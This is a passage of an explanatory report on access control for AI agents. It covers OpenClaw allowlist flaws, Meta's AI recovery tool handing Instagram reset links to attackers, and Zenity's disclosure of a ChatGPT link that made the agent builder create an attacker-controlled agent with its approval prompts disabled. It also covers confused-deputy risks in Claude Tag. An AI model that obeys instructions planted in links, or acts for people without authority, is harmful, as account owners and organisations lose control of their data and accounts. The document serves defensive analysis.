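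The researchers propose a single identity check that every adapter must use. Developers would write and audit it once, and it would accept only permanent identifiers assigned by the messaging service. A similar shared component would verify webhooks, and every adapter would have to pass the same tests. The researchers believe the identity check would have prevented all 13 allowlist flaws. That may be too optimistic, because a shared function cannot tell whether the value it receives is permanent. The author of each adapter would still have to supply the right field, though reviewers would know which field to check.

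Later findings support the diagnosis. Security engineer Philip Garabandic used an AI tool to search for patterns in OpenClaw's past vulnerabilities and found five more cases of the same mistake, according to IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026). The maintainers had fixed the Telegram adapter but not the others.

Public advisories show that the mistake persisted in other channels after it was fixed for Telegram. Version 2026.5.3 fixed it for Slack and for Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging service (OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* and OSV's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026)). Version 2026.5.7 fixed it for Discord, according to *CVE-2026-53849* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. OSV's *CVE-2026-62224* (2026) describes the Microsoft Teams flaw, which was fixed in 2026.5.12, about three months after the Telegram fix.

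Matrix, an open network of independently run servers, had the problem twice. OSV's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* explains that in the first case, the adapter accepted display names and ignored the server part of a user's ID, so it treated an "alice" on a trusted server and an "alice" on an attacker's server as the same person. Version 2026.2.2 fixed this, but in July GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) again reported that Matrix allowlists could match display names.

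The Nextcloud adapter repeated the mistake with rooms, comparing their names, which two rooms can share, instead of the permanent tokens that distinguish them. GitLab's *GHSA-5f7h-p83x-5vc2* (2026) is a withdrawn duplicate of the main advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-35624.

For essentially the same error, Slack and Zalo got severity scores of 8.6 out of 10, while Teams got 2.3. Such scores depend on assumptions about how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage follows. For any particular owner, the damage also depends on the agent's tools. An impostor could do far more with an agent that can open Mara's files than with one that only answers questions about opening hours.

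OpenClaw has since introduced a shared access check much like the one the researchers proposed. Each adapter supplies a stable sender ID and facts about the conversation, and common code applies the allowlists, pairing approvals and group rules. The check also covers actions other than messages. For example, it can require that whoever presses a button in the chat also sent the original request.

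OpenClaw's documentation for access groups lists 19 integrations that use the shared code for checking senders. Matrix is not among them, although the list may be incomplete. OpenClaw still labels this code experimental, and adapters by outside developers can still use an older version.

### What users and developers report

Security advisories cover flaws that somebody reported to the project and the project accepted. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines public complaints and discussions instead. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums about OpenClaw and related subjects, written between January and July 2026, and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

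The researchers classified each of the 342 reports using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A report could get several labels, and they assigned 521 in total. Access problems were the largest category, with 184 labels (35.3%), followed by exposure of sensitive data with 96 (18.4%) and injection with 87 (16.7%).

Both studies suggest that access is a major source of trouble, but their figures measure different things, since 35.3% is a share of labels and the advisory study's 25.3% is a share of advisories. The access category also covers much more than sender checks, including gateways left open to the internet and agents that exceed their permissions. Akhond and colleagues give no separate figure for sender checks. One Reddit user complained that OpenClaw had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, which is an access problem but doesn't suggest that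 a stranger got past the allowlist.

Reddit also has a disproportionate influence on the result. It supplied fewer than half of the reports but 329 of the 521 labels, because one post often described several problems. A worried user who lists everything that could go wrong may therefore affect the result more than a developer who documents a single flaw.

Akhond and colleagues treat the reports as concerns rather than confirmed vulnerabilities, and do not use them to estimate how common any problem is. Public forums overrepresent visible failures, while companies may deal with their own privately.

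The selection of posts also adds uncertainty. Two language models screened the posts, and people reviewed those that both flagged. To check for omissions, the researchers read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that belonged in the study. This is reassuring, but a sample of 200 could easily contain no such posts even if 1% of all rejected posts belonged in the study. If the models rejected 20,000 posts, that rate would mean 200 missed reports, more than the study kept. The researchers describe their counts as lower bounds.

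They also collected 543 security suggestions from the Reddit comments. The most common type, at 27%, was limiting what the agent can access. One commenter recommended giving the agent a GitHub token that could only open pull requests. Such a limit still helps if an impostor gets past the sender check.

### What a correct sender check cannot show

Even if every signature is valid and the allowlist contains only permanent IDs, a message from Dana's account shows only that somebody or something used the account. Someone may have picked up her unlocked phone, or an attacker may have stolen the account. Dana may also have her own agent that writes from her number, as Mara's agent does from hers. Mara's agent would receive the same sender ID in each case.

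Even a permanent ID can come to refer to someone else. WhatsApp allowlist entries are phone numbers, which phone companies reassign, so an entry that Mara never removes may eventually identify a stranger. Telegram usernames carry a similar risk, but a phone number usually takes longer to pass to someone else, and an attacker cannot simply choose the one they want.

The check also doesn't determine whether the request is permitted. Mara may have approved Dana so that Dana can ask for invoices, but Dana's ID will still match if she asks for the firm's salary records. Someone has to decide separately which files and tools her requests may reach. Even after the check, the model can misjudge a person's authority, for example because someone on Discord has copied the owner's name, or follow an instruction hidden in an email that Dana forwards.

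## Taking over accounts and agents through chat

When someone loses the password to an account, the service needs another way to check that they own it. In spring 2026 Meta let an AI support tool handle part of this work on Instagram. The tool gave password reset links to people who didn't own the accounts, and attackers used the links to take over accounts.

### The Instagram recovery case

Meta (2026) announced in March that it was introducing its AI support assistant worldwide on Facebook and Instagram. The company wanted the assistant to carry out requests such as password resets as well as answer questions, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. It had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security blog Cybersecguru's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram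 account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes the recovery tool, High Touch Support. A locked-out user could ask it to email them a password reset link. Anyone who opens such a link can choose a new password, so it should go only to an address already associated with the account. But when people asked the tool to use a new address, the system sent the link there.

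Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users, dates the problem from 17 April to 31 May 2026, the day Meta discovered it. According to Krebs on Security, word of the method was spreading through several Telegram channels that day. That weekend, attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also reports the takeover of the cosmetics company Sephora's account. The hackers also claimed to have seized short account names allegedly worth more than half a million dollars on resale.

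In its March announcement, Meta had credited other AI systems with preventing an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. It has not explained in its filings why the abuse of the recovery tool continued for more than six weeks.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give the number of people affected as 20,225, including 30 in Maine. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) reported "at least" 20,225, while The Decoder also used "up to". Meta's letter to Nebraska supports "up to". It calls that state's count of 37 an upper bound because the owners themselves may have accessed some of the accounts. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, the true total is probably lower than 20,225.

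The Nebraska count covers people without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an outsider had probably entered. It leaves out anyone whose password an attacker reset without managing to log in. The total averages about 450 accounts a day, but Meta has not published daily figures, and many of the takeovers may have come at the end, when the method was circulating widely.

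Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* noted that early reports disagreed about whether it stopped the attack. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported that attackers were bypassing it, but the hackers who released a video of the method said the method had failed on every account that used two-factor authentication.

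Some of the confusion may have come from treating a password reset and a login as the same thing. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that hackers could request a reset even for an account with two-factor authentication. According to Meta, the new password let them in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security wrote that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have been enough to keep them out.

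The second factor helped because attackers could not also use the recovery tool to bypass it. People lose phones as well as passwords, but a support assistant that could switch off two-factor authentication on request would need an equally reliable check before doing so.

An attacker who got into an account could read direct messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. If the owner had linked a Facebook or Threads account, the attacker might have reached that too. Meta told the states it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed.

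On 31 May, Meta turned off the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links the tool had already produced. It also put every potentially affected account behind a security check and told the owners to choose new passwords. The notice to users is dated 12 June, but the Maine listing gives 19 June as the notification date. According to the listing, Meta offered no identity theft protection.

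Some users disputed Meta's claim that the problem was fixed. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported further takeovers a day after that claim. Android Authority relayed developers' claims that Meta had removed only a button and left the system behind it reachable, which contradicts Meta's letter. Some owners may have been late to notice an earlier takeover, or mistaken Meta's own password reset messages for an attack, but the public evidence doesn't show whether takeovers continued after the fix.

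### A persuadable chatbot or a missing check

At first, reporters and researchers said that attackers had talked a chatbot into helping them. 404 Media presented the case as evidence of the "extreme risk" of handing support to AI. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to persuade or trick.

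In its letter, Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path" for the system's failure to properly verify the email address. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that internal checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself" (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the model was too easy to persuade, Meta could train it to be more suspicious, screen conversations for manipulation or pass doubtful cases to a person. These measures would stop some attackers, but others could keep rewording their requests until one worked. If a check was missing, Meta could add ordinary code that compares the address in the request with the one on the account and blocks the link if they differ. The wording of the request would then make no difference, and a developer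 could test the fix by entering an unregistered address.

The reported details of the attack fit Meta's explanation better. The attackers made a plain request, without an elaborate story. An honest user who had changed email provider might write the same thing, so even a more suspicious model would have had no good reason to treat them differently. It would have needed information from outside the conversation, such as the registered address, and code can compare two addresses more reliably than a model can.

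Willison (2026) also thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection. The tool did what Meta had built it to do, but for the wrong person. He objects to Meta's decision to give a support bot the power to complete an account takeover in a single step, and this objection holds even if Meta's explanation is correct. "Functioned as intended" describes one part of a system that, as a whole, gave strangers access to other people's accounts. Meta's explanation is also based on its own investigation, and the company has an interest in defending its AI products.

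The sources also disagree on whether the assistant added the new address to the Instagram account, which affects the fix. Krebs on Security and Gizmodo report that it first linked the address to the account and then sent the means of resetting the password. Meta's letter mentions only a link sent to an unregistered address. If the assistant could add addresses, comparing the requester's address with those on file at the time of the reset would be too late, because the attacker's address would already be there. The service would also have to check whether the requester was entitled to add it.

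A strict comparison also shuts out people who have lost access to both their email and their password. Cybersecguru listed relinking a lost email address among the common tasks that Meta wanted the assistant to handle. These users need another way to prove who they are. If a model judges that proof, Goldin's warning applies, because an attacker could invent a convincing story. The service could instead warn the old address and wait several days before making the change. Honest users would have to wait too, but an owner who still had access to the old address could object before losing the account.

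### After the shutdown

In its letter of 5 June, Meta wrote that it would repair the address check before relaunching the tool and would review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. A week later it told users that it had fixed the bug but did not mention a relaunch.

It is unclear whether Meta has restored the tool. A Meta product page offers help with resetting passwords and regaining access, including for some logged-out users in the United States and Canada. But the page is undated and closely follows the wording of the March announcement, so Meta may have written it before the incident. It also describes the support assistant in general, which may be available without the recovery tool. Meta does not appear to have publicly announced a relaunch.

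No regulator appears to have announced a penalty or other enforcement action over the case. The filings in Maine and Nebraska are Meta's own reports of the breach, and their publication doesn't mean that either state has investigated the company or found that it broke the law.

### When someone steals the owner's chat account

A thief who takes over an Instagram account can read the owner's messages and post in their name. If the owner directs an agent through a chat account, a thief who takes over that account can also use the agent's tools.

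If a thief takes over Mara's Telegram account, the thief's messages pass the sender check and OpenClaw treats them as hers. Giving the agent its own phone number would not prevent this, because the thief writes to it from Mara's account.

The thief could then ask about anything in the main session, including what Mara wrote on WhatsApp, or have the agent send Dana a false invoice from Mara's number. If the agent can read Mara's email, it can read the password reset links that other services send her, so the thief could take over those accounts too. If her Telegram account is the command owner, the thief can change the agent's configuration. Any approval request that arrives in the same chat would go to the thief.

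Most disclosed cases involve software flaws, so it is hard to know how often thieves direct agents through stolen chat accounts. Once Mara recovers her Telegram account and logs out the thief's devices, the thief can't send new requests from it. But OpenClaw's documented behaviour indicates that earlier requests may still have effects that she would have to repair.

| What the thief may leave behind | Why it remains | What Mara has to do |
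|---|---|---|
| Other approved senders | OpenClaw keeps its own record of approvals | Remove anyone she did not approve |
| A task in progress | A run can last up to 48 hours by default | Stop the run |
| Scheduled tasks | The gateway starts them without a new message | Cancel any she did not set up |
| False information in memory | The agent can use it in later conversations | Read and correct the memory files |
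| Copies of files and passwords | They are already outside her control | Change the passwords and warn the people concerned |

Two-factor authentication makes the messaging account harder to steal. Mara could also approve her Telegram account without making it the command owner. She could then no longer change the agent's settings from her phone, but a thief couldn't use the owner-only commands to change them either. This protects her less under the default settings for a single owner, which let the agent run commands on her computer without asking.

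### Changing the allowlist by command

An attacker may not need the owner's account if a less privileged one can change the agent's settings. OpenClaw's gateway gives the programs that connect to it, called clients, different levels of permission. Clients with write permission can send chat messages through the gateway, but only clients with administrator permission are supposed to change the configuration.

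OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) describes a gap in this division. The gateway refused direct configuration edits from a client with write permission. But when the same client used a chat command to change an allowlist, OpenClaw checked only that the sender could use commands, and saved the change without checking for administrator permission.

Suppose Mara had given a colleague a control screen that could send messages to the agent but not change its settings. The colleague could still have added a friend to the allowlist for direct messages or groups, and the friend's messages would then have passed the sender check. Because OpenClaw saved the change to its configuration, the friend would have stayed on the list even after Mara withdrew the colleague's access.

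The developers already knew that chat commands could be used this way and had added an administrator check to the commands for changing the general configuration and managing plugins, but not to the one for allowlists. Version 2026.3.24 fixed the flaw, which OSV rates as high severity. An attacker first needed a client with write permission, so a stranger on Telegram could not get in through this flaw alone.

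Meta's description of "a separate code path" suggests a similar mistake. When software offers several ways to make the same change, developers have to remember to include the check in each one. The OpenClaw advisory recommends checking for administrator permission just before the allowlist command saves the settings. Putting the check in the shared code that saves every change would also cover commands that developers add later, though that code would still need information about which client made the request.

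### An agent built from a link

In July 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed a way to create an agent that an attacker controlled from the start. The attack affected OpenAI's workspace agents, which employees set up with ChatGPT's agent builder. *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (Zenity, 2026) explains that a ChatGPT link could carry instructions for the builder. When an employee opened the link, the builder followed the instructions without checking that the employee had written or approved them.

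Zenity found that the builder could then create an agent, connect it to applications the employee had already authorised, turn off its approval prompts and publish it. The builder could also schedule the agent to receive further instructions from the attacker. The employee only had to open the link. Depending on what the employee had connected, the agent could reach email, calendars, stored files, Slack or Teams.

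Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, called the result "a forged insider" as opposed to a forged request. Forged requests are an old problem on the web, where a link can make a logged-in person's browser submit something the person never intended, such as a change of address. Such a request typically carries out one action, but this one created an agent that could keep working for the attacker long after the click. The attacker did not need to steal the employee's password, so changing it might not have stopped the agent.

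Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June. According to Zenity, OpenAI acknowledged the report within a day and fixed the flaw within four days by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that there is no evidence that anyone abused it. The fix closed this route completely because the link no longer contains any text for the builder to follow. It would not have removed agents already created this way, so an administrator who wanted to be sure would have had to check the organisation's existing agents.

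Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, plays up the danger in its announcement. It describes every organisation that used workspace agents with connected applications as exposed. That is true in that an employee at any of them could have opened a malicious link, but the dozen attack scenarios were Zenity's own demonstrations. In some, the forged agent sent colleagues messages that led to the creation of more forged agents.

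The damage also depended on how much the builder could do without the employee's confirmation. The same instructions could give an agent access to a mailbox and remove the prompts that might have alerted the employee. If the builder had required confirmation for either step, opening the link would not have been enough to complete the attack.

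## Whose permissions the agent uses

Zenity's forged agent could reach email and files because the employee who opened the link had already connected those accounts. Many legitimate agents also work through a person's own accounts. Under delegated access, an agent uses the requester's credentials and permissions, so it can open only what the requester can. Under agent identity, the agent has its own accounts and permissions, and everyone allowed to direct it shares them.

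The choice matters more in a shared channel, where people with different permissions direct the same agent, than for a personal agent, whose owner is usually the only person making requests. Anthropic uses both arrangements. It explains that in the ordinary Claude apps, Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service and can't reach a file that the person can't open. In Slack channels, Claude Tag normally uses its own accounts.

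### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

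The system checked whether the compiler could write to the file but not whether the user could, so the user did not have to break into anything or pretend to be someone else. An agent with its own accounts can cause the same problem. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, gives the example of a product manager who gets Claude to reverse a software release, which the manager could never do directly.

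Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents, but Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes the same behaviour. Someone without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the administrator has given the channel access to it. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary for agents that work with whole teams.

Whether Claude is a confused deputy here depends on what the administrator intended. If the administrator connected the repository so that product managers could ask about the code, Claude is doing its job. If the administrator had only the engineers in mind, Claude is giving product managers access they should not have. The setting is the same in both cases because it specifies the channel, not the people in it.

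### What Ana gets under each rule

Ana is a product manager who shares a channel with several engineers. Her own accounts let her read the team's tickets and her draft launch plan, but not the code repository. The channel's agent can read the tickets and the repository, but not her plan.

Let P(user) be everything the user's own accounts allow, and B(channel) everything the administrator has allowed the agent to do in the channel. In this example:

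P(Ana) = {tickets, launch plan}

B(channel) = {tickets, repository}

A company could also require both checks. The limit would then be P(Ana) ∩ B(channel), which contains only what appears in both sets.

| Rule | Limit | What Ana gets | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | P(Ana) | Tickets and launch plan | The agent can't answer her questions about the code |
| Agent identity | B(channel) | Tickets and repository | She learns what is in code she may not open, and the agent can't use her plan |
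| Both checks | P(Ana) ∩ B(channel) | Tickets | The agent can use neither the code nor her plan, and the company has to match her Slack account to her account in each service |

Agent identity gives Ana more access than her own permissions would, but it can give a colleague with broader permissions less. Suppose Ben, an engineer, can also change the company's production server. Under delegated access, the agent could change the server while working for Ben, including by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in a document. Under agent identity it could not, because the server is not in B(channel). *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), by the security company Tenable, likewise notes that people who act through Claude cannot bring their own privileges with them.

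Even if the agent checks both sets of permissions, it does not control who sees the answer. Ben has permission to read the repository, so the agent may answer his question about it, but Ana, who does not have permission, can read the reply in the channel. Borah treats this as a separate risk from Ana making the request herself.

To prevent both problems, the administrator would have to limit B(channel) to what every member may access. Anthropic suggests something close to this, setting a channel's access according to its "least-privileged member", but a channel may not have one. Ana can open a plan that Ben can't, and Ben can open a repository that she can't. The safe limit is the tickets, which both can open, so the engineers would lose the agent's help with code in that channel because Ana is there.

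### Why Claude has its own accounts

Anthropic gives two main reasons why Claude doesn't act with the requester's permissions in channels. First, several people may direct the same task, such as three engineers and a product manager debugging together, and no one person's permissions would always be the right ones. Second, agents also schedule work and respond to events after the requester has logged off. Anthropic says the length of task an agent can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, which would make such work more common.

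When several people direct an agent, the system could apply the permissions of whoever made the latest request. If Ana took over a task from Ben, and only Ben could access the repository, the agent would lose that access. But it would already have read the code, and its earlier findings would still be in the thread. Changing the permissions would therefore protect little unless the agent also started again without the results it got using Ben's access.

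An agent can use delegated access for unattended work, since an OAuth token can keep working after its owner logs out. A weekly report would then run on Ana's credentials while she was on holiday, but it might fail if the company closed her accounts when she left. An agent with its own account doesn't depend on an employee's account in this way. An administrator can also cut off the agent's account everywhere at once, without searching through dozens of employees' accounts.

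Whether a shared channel can give access to someone's private documents depends on how the administrator sets it up. Anthropic also argued in June that it never could, because the channel contained no personal credentials. But according to Tenable, Claude reuses the OAuth credential of the administrator who made the connection for services such as Google Drive. If that person signs in with an everyday work account, the channel may get access to the administrator's own documents. In its *Per-service connection guides*, Anthropic tells administrators to always connect a dedicated account for Claude, not their personal login.

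### Setting a channel's access

Administrators control what Claude can reach with access bundles, which group credentials, repositories and other tools. According to Anthropic, they can attach a bundle to every connected Slack workspace, to one workspace or to a single channel. A channel gets the bundles from all three levels. If the workspace has the ticket tracker and Ana's channel has the repository, Claude can use both in her channel.

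Adding access to one channel is easier than removing it. A channel's bundle adds to the workspace's bundle without replacing it, so a repository attached to the workspace is available in all its ordinary channels. But when there are several credentials for the same service, Claude uses only the one attached closest to the channel, even if the service refuses it. An administrator can therefore give the workspace a read-only key to the company's database and give the data team's private channel a key that can also change it.

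According to Anthropic's June account, each private channel had its own identity, while the public channels in a workspace shared one. Memory follows similar boundaries. In a private channel, Claude can read the workspace's shared notes, but it saves what it learns only to that channel's notes. Notes from public channels are available across the workspace.

Claude works in a separate sandbox for each thread, and Anthropic keeps the stored credentials outside it. When Claude looks up a ticket, its request goes through Agent Proxy, a checkpoint between the sandbox and outside services. If the channel's rules allow the destination, the proxy adds the right credential and forwards the request. Otherwise, it blocks the request. Requests to GitHub go through a different proxy.

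The model never receives the key, so no message can make it post the key in Slack. A message could still make it send a request that uses the key. Agent Proxy's rules cover destinations and types of request, but not whether Ana has permission to see the result.

Anthropic reports that the teams that benefit most grant generous access from the start, because Claude can combine information from several systems. But it also recommends starting with a few channels, reading the audit records and adding access "one deliberate grant at a time". Borah recommends starting with read-only access, which limits the damage from a mistake but prevents Claude from filing the ticket or fixing the code it has just examined. Adding access gradually is safer for a company that does not yet know who is in each channel.

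### When joining a channel gives access

Suppose someone invites Ana to the engineers' channel so that she can follow a launch. Her GitHub permissions stay the same, but she can now ask Claude about the repository. Tenable concludes that Slack channel settings have become part of a company's access control. It recommends reviewing channel members and bundles together, and requiring approval for invitations to channels with sensitive access. Otherwise, a colleague may invite Ana without knowing what Claude can access there.

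Tenable writes that an invitation gives the newcomer no new permissions, while Borah considers it a grant of access. Tenable is right that GitHub still does not list Ana as someone who may read the repository. Her absence from the list does little to protect a trade secret in the code, because Claude can summarise the code for her. It does matter in an audit, because a company that checks only GitHub's list will not see that Ana can learn what the code contains.

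Tenable, which describes itself as a partner of Anthropic, reported its concerns to the company on 30 June through a programme for disclosing security flaws. Anthropic replied within about two and a half hours, explaining how the access model works, and confirmed two days later that it had passed Tenable's feedback on the setup process to the product team. Tenable analysed what happens when the access rules work as designed and did not report a way to get around them.

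People who join later can also read the channel's earlier messages, including Claude's answers. If the administrator removes the repository from the bundle, Claude can't look up anything new in it, but what Claude has already posted stays in the channel.

In most Slack workspaces, any member can join a public channel. Anthropic warns that attaching a bundle to a public channel gives the bundle's access to everyone who joins, and recommends keeping powerful credentials in private channels.

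A channel's name can also affect access. An administrator can attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as those beginning with "inc-" for incidents. Claude then has the right tools as soon as someone opens a channel for a new incident. But anyone who can rename a channel can also change which bundles apply to it, so Anthropic advises against putting powerful credentials in bundles with broad name patterns.

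### Restricting who can ask

According to Anthropic, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can use Claude in channels by default, even without a Claude account. On the Team plan, an administrator can generally restrict access to people in the company's Claude organisation. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator can restrict access by role.

If Ana's role does not include Claude Tag, Claude refuses her requests. According to Anthropic, it can still read her replies in a colleague's thread, but it treats them as background. All the standard roles include Claude Tag, so to block her, the administrator has to give her a custom role without it. If she also belongs to a group whose role includes it, she keeps her access.

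The restriction applies across the workspace. Claude Tag has no allowlist of requesters for a single channel, so the company can't let Ana use Claude in the product channel but block her in the engineers' channel if she belongs to both. An administrator could write such a rule into the channel's standing instructions, but Anthropic describes these as guidance, not an enforced limit. By default, channel members who belong to the company's Claude organisation can also edit the instructions.

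### Guests and other companies

Companies can invite contractors or clients into particular Slack channels as guests. By default, Claude does not respond in a channel that includes a guest. If an administrator chooses the "Channel only" setting, Claude loses everything it inherits from the workspace but keeps the bundles attached directly to the channel. Guests can ask Claude to use those bundles but can't approve its requests for permission.

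If a guest joins while Claude is working with its usual access, Claude restarts the conversation with less access the next time a workspace member writes in the thread. Even with the "Full access" setting, Claude will not search the workspace or read other channels while a guest is present, because the results might include messages that the guest can't open in Slack.

Claude Tag therefore takes account of the audience when outsiders are present. Under "Channel only", Claude can reach less for everyone in the channel when a guest joins. Its access stays the same when Ana joins, although she has no more right to read the repository than the guest does.

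Slack Connect lets two companies share a channel. Claude is off in these channels by default, and if an administrator turns it on, it never gets more than channel-only access. A bundle attached directly to the channel normally still applies, even if the administrator attached it before the other company joined. The other company's staff can then use the connected tools and repositories through Claude. Anthropic tells administrators to check the channel's bundles and memory before sharing it.

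### Direct messages and personal connectors

In a one-to-one direct message, Claude uses delegated access if the sender has connected a Claude account. Ana can ask it to read her launch plan, but it can't read the repository for her. Other services record the work under her name, except for pull requests, which Claude opens through its own GitHub app. In July, Anthropic's *How agent identity works* still listed the user as the author of pull requests, so companies that use the author's name to trace changes need to check the current behaviour.

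On the default settings, Claude can use its own identity to answer direct messages from someone without a Claude account for up to seven days. It has the same bundles as it would in a channel that the person creates in that workspace. If the repository belongs to the workspace's bundle, Ana could ask about it without any colleague seeing the exchange. Group direct messages also use the workspace's access, and an administrator can't attach a bundle to just one of them.

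Anthropic announced on 24 September that people could use their own connectors in channels too, according to *Claude Tag*, a reference page on a personal website. A connector links Claude to an outside service such as a calendar or file store. Ana can now ask Claude in the channel to compare her launch plan with the finished code. Claude reads the code with the channel's access and, after Ana agrees, reads the plan with hers.

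For Ana's own task, the limit becomes the union P(Ana) ∪ B(channel), which contains everything in either set. In the example, she gets the tickets, the repository and, if she has connected the service that holds it, the launch plan. The feature makes Claude more useful to her, but it doesn't address the confused deputy problem. Anthropic confirms that Claude can still summarise a document she can't open if the channel's own connector can open it.

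A user's colleagues can't use her connectors in their requests, and scheduled tasks can't use them either. This suggests, despite Anthropic's argument in June, that delegated access can work in a shared channel if each request belongs to one person. Scheduled work still needs the agent's own accounts, which supports Anthropic's other reason for agent identity.

Claude posts its answer in the channel, where people who cannot open Ana's plan can read it. She can choose to review every result before Claude posts it. Otherwise, an automatic check holds back material that looks sensitive, but it does not verify that the other members have access to the source. Administrators cannot turn the feature off for the whole organisation, though they can manage the connectors it uses.

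### Finding out who asked

When Claude uses the channel's access to read the repository for Ana, the request reaches GitHub from Claude's account, not hers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised administrators a log of each task with the requester's name, and Borah also describes one. But Anthropic's current documentation says there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked".

Claude Tag records who created each scheduled task. Its pull requests and code changes link back to the Slack thread they came from, so an investigator can usually see who requested them. To trace a database query, the investigator may have to start with the time in the database's own log and look for a matching conversation. Enterprise customers with access to Anthropic's Compliance API can also read transcripts of Claude's sessions, including its tool calls. Anthropic warns that the exported list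 of network requests can miss some.

Claude can add itself to a public channel when a member selects it or when the channel's name fits a pattern. According to Anthropic, Slack's own log then records that Claude joined, but not who or what prompted it.

Claude identifies itself to some cloud services with a short-lived signed token. The token names the organisation and the channel's agent, but not the person who made the request or that person's roles. A company can program its own gateway to refuse requests from the marketing channel, but the gateway can't use the token to apply P(Ana) ∩ B(channel), because the token doesn't show that Ana made the request.

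### The checks Anthropic has planned

In June, Anthropic announced plans for an "identity-aware overlay", which would let Claude act only if both the channel's access and the requester's permissions allowed it. This is the intersection in the example, and it would stop Claude from reading the repository for Ana. Anthropic also planned one-time grants that would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently expanding the agent's access.

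Neither feature appears to have shipped by early December 2026. Borah wrote in August that both were still to come, and Anthropic's current documentation states that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked". Anthropic's *Release notes* up to 12 November don't mention either feature, but this is weak evidence because they also omit personal connectors in channels.

Ana can approve the use of her personal connectors for a single task, which lends Claude access she already has. This resembles a one-time grant, but she still can't get a temporary exception that lets the channel's agent use something outside its bundles.

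Until the overlay arrives, a company can get part of its effect by creating a private channel only for people who have permission to read the repository, and attaching the repository only there. Every member can then ask about the code and see the answers without gaining improper access. Somebody has to remove members from the channel when they lose access to the repository, because Claude Tag does not check channel membership against repository access.

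### Other agents in Slack and Teams

Slack's GitHub integration uses delegated access. According to Tenable, when a user types a GitHub command, the integration uses that user's own GitHub token and shows only what the user is allowed to see. Slack's Jira and Asana apps work the same way, Tenable reports. This suits a short command from one person. Tenable recommends per-user access wherever the task allows it, and shared accounts for long-running or team-owned work.

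Anthropic has also offered delegated access for programming in Slack. According to its July documentation, Claude Code in Slack ran under the requester's account and opened pull requests in that person's name. It could look identical to Claude Tag in a conversation, but the name on the pull request was one way to tell which permissions Claude had used.

OpenAI warns that @ChatGPT in Slack and Teams may not be able to open everything the user can, so its access does not depend on the user's permissions alone. OpenAI's warning is consistent with @ChatGPT using only its own permissions, or with a check of both its permissions and the user's. An administrator can test this by having someone who lacks access to a harmless document ask @ChatGPT to summarise it. If @ChatGPT provides a summary, it is not applying that person's permissions to the document.

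Microsoft's identity system for agents can represent either arrangement. It gives agents their own identities and issues tokens that identify who or what is acting and any delegation involved. A service that receives a token could use it to check a user's permissions as well as the agent's. The token format does not show which permissions a particular agent in Teams uses, so an administrator has to check that for each agent.

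CNOE, an open-source project for teams that run software platforms, has designed a Slack agent that connects each action to the person who started it. Users sign in through their company's identity system and link their own accounts, and the tokens record each step of the delegation. The agent gets only the permissions it needs for the task. This design would let investigators see who started an action, which Claude's tokens don't record, but each user must link their accounts before asking for help. Claude Tag can answer a new member of a channel immediately because it does not need to know what that person may access elsewhere.

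## Instructions from people without authority

If no code checks what each requester may do, the model has to decide whose requests to follow. Suppose Mara has approved Tom, a contractor, to use her agent in their Telegram group, and he asks it what the firm pays its other contractors. The message comes from his own account, his sender ID is on the allowlist, and the agent can open the file with those figures, so whether he gets them depends on the model's judgement.

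Tom's request differs from an indirect prompt injection because he asks openly. When an email contains hidden instructions, the model's mistake is to treat the email's text as a request. Tom is making a real request, so the model has to work out whether he is entitled to an answer, and nothing he writes can prove that he is.

### What the model knows about the requester

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the code of OpenClaw and three related programs to see what sender information each passes to the model. None gave the model a permanent user ID or a list of what the user may do. One program, SecLawAI, added the Telegram chat ID and the sender's first name, which need not be genuine or unique. Another, IronClaw, kept a permanent ID for its own use but removed it before the text reached the model.

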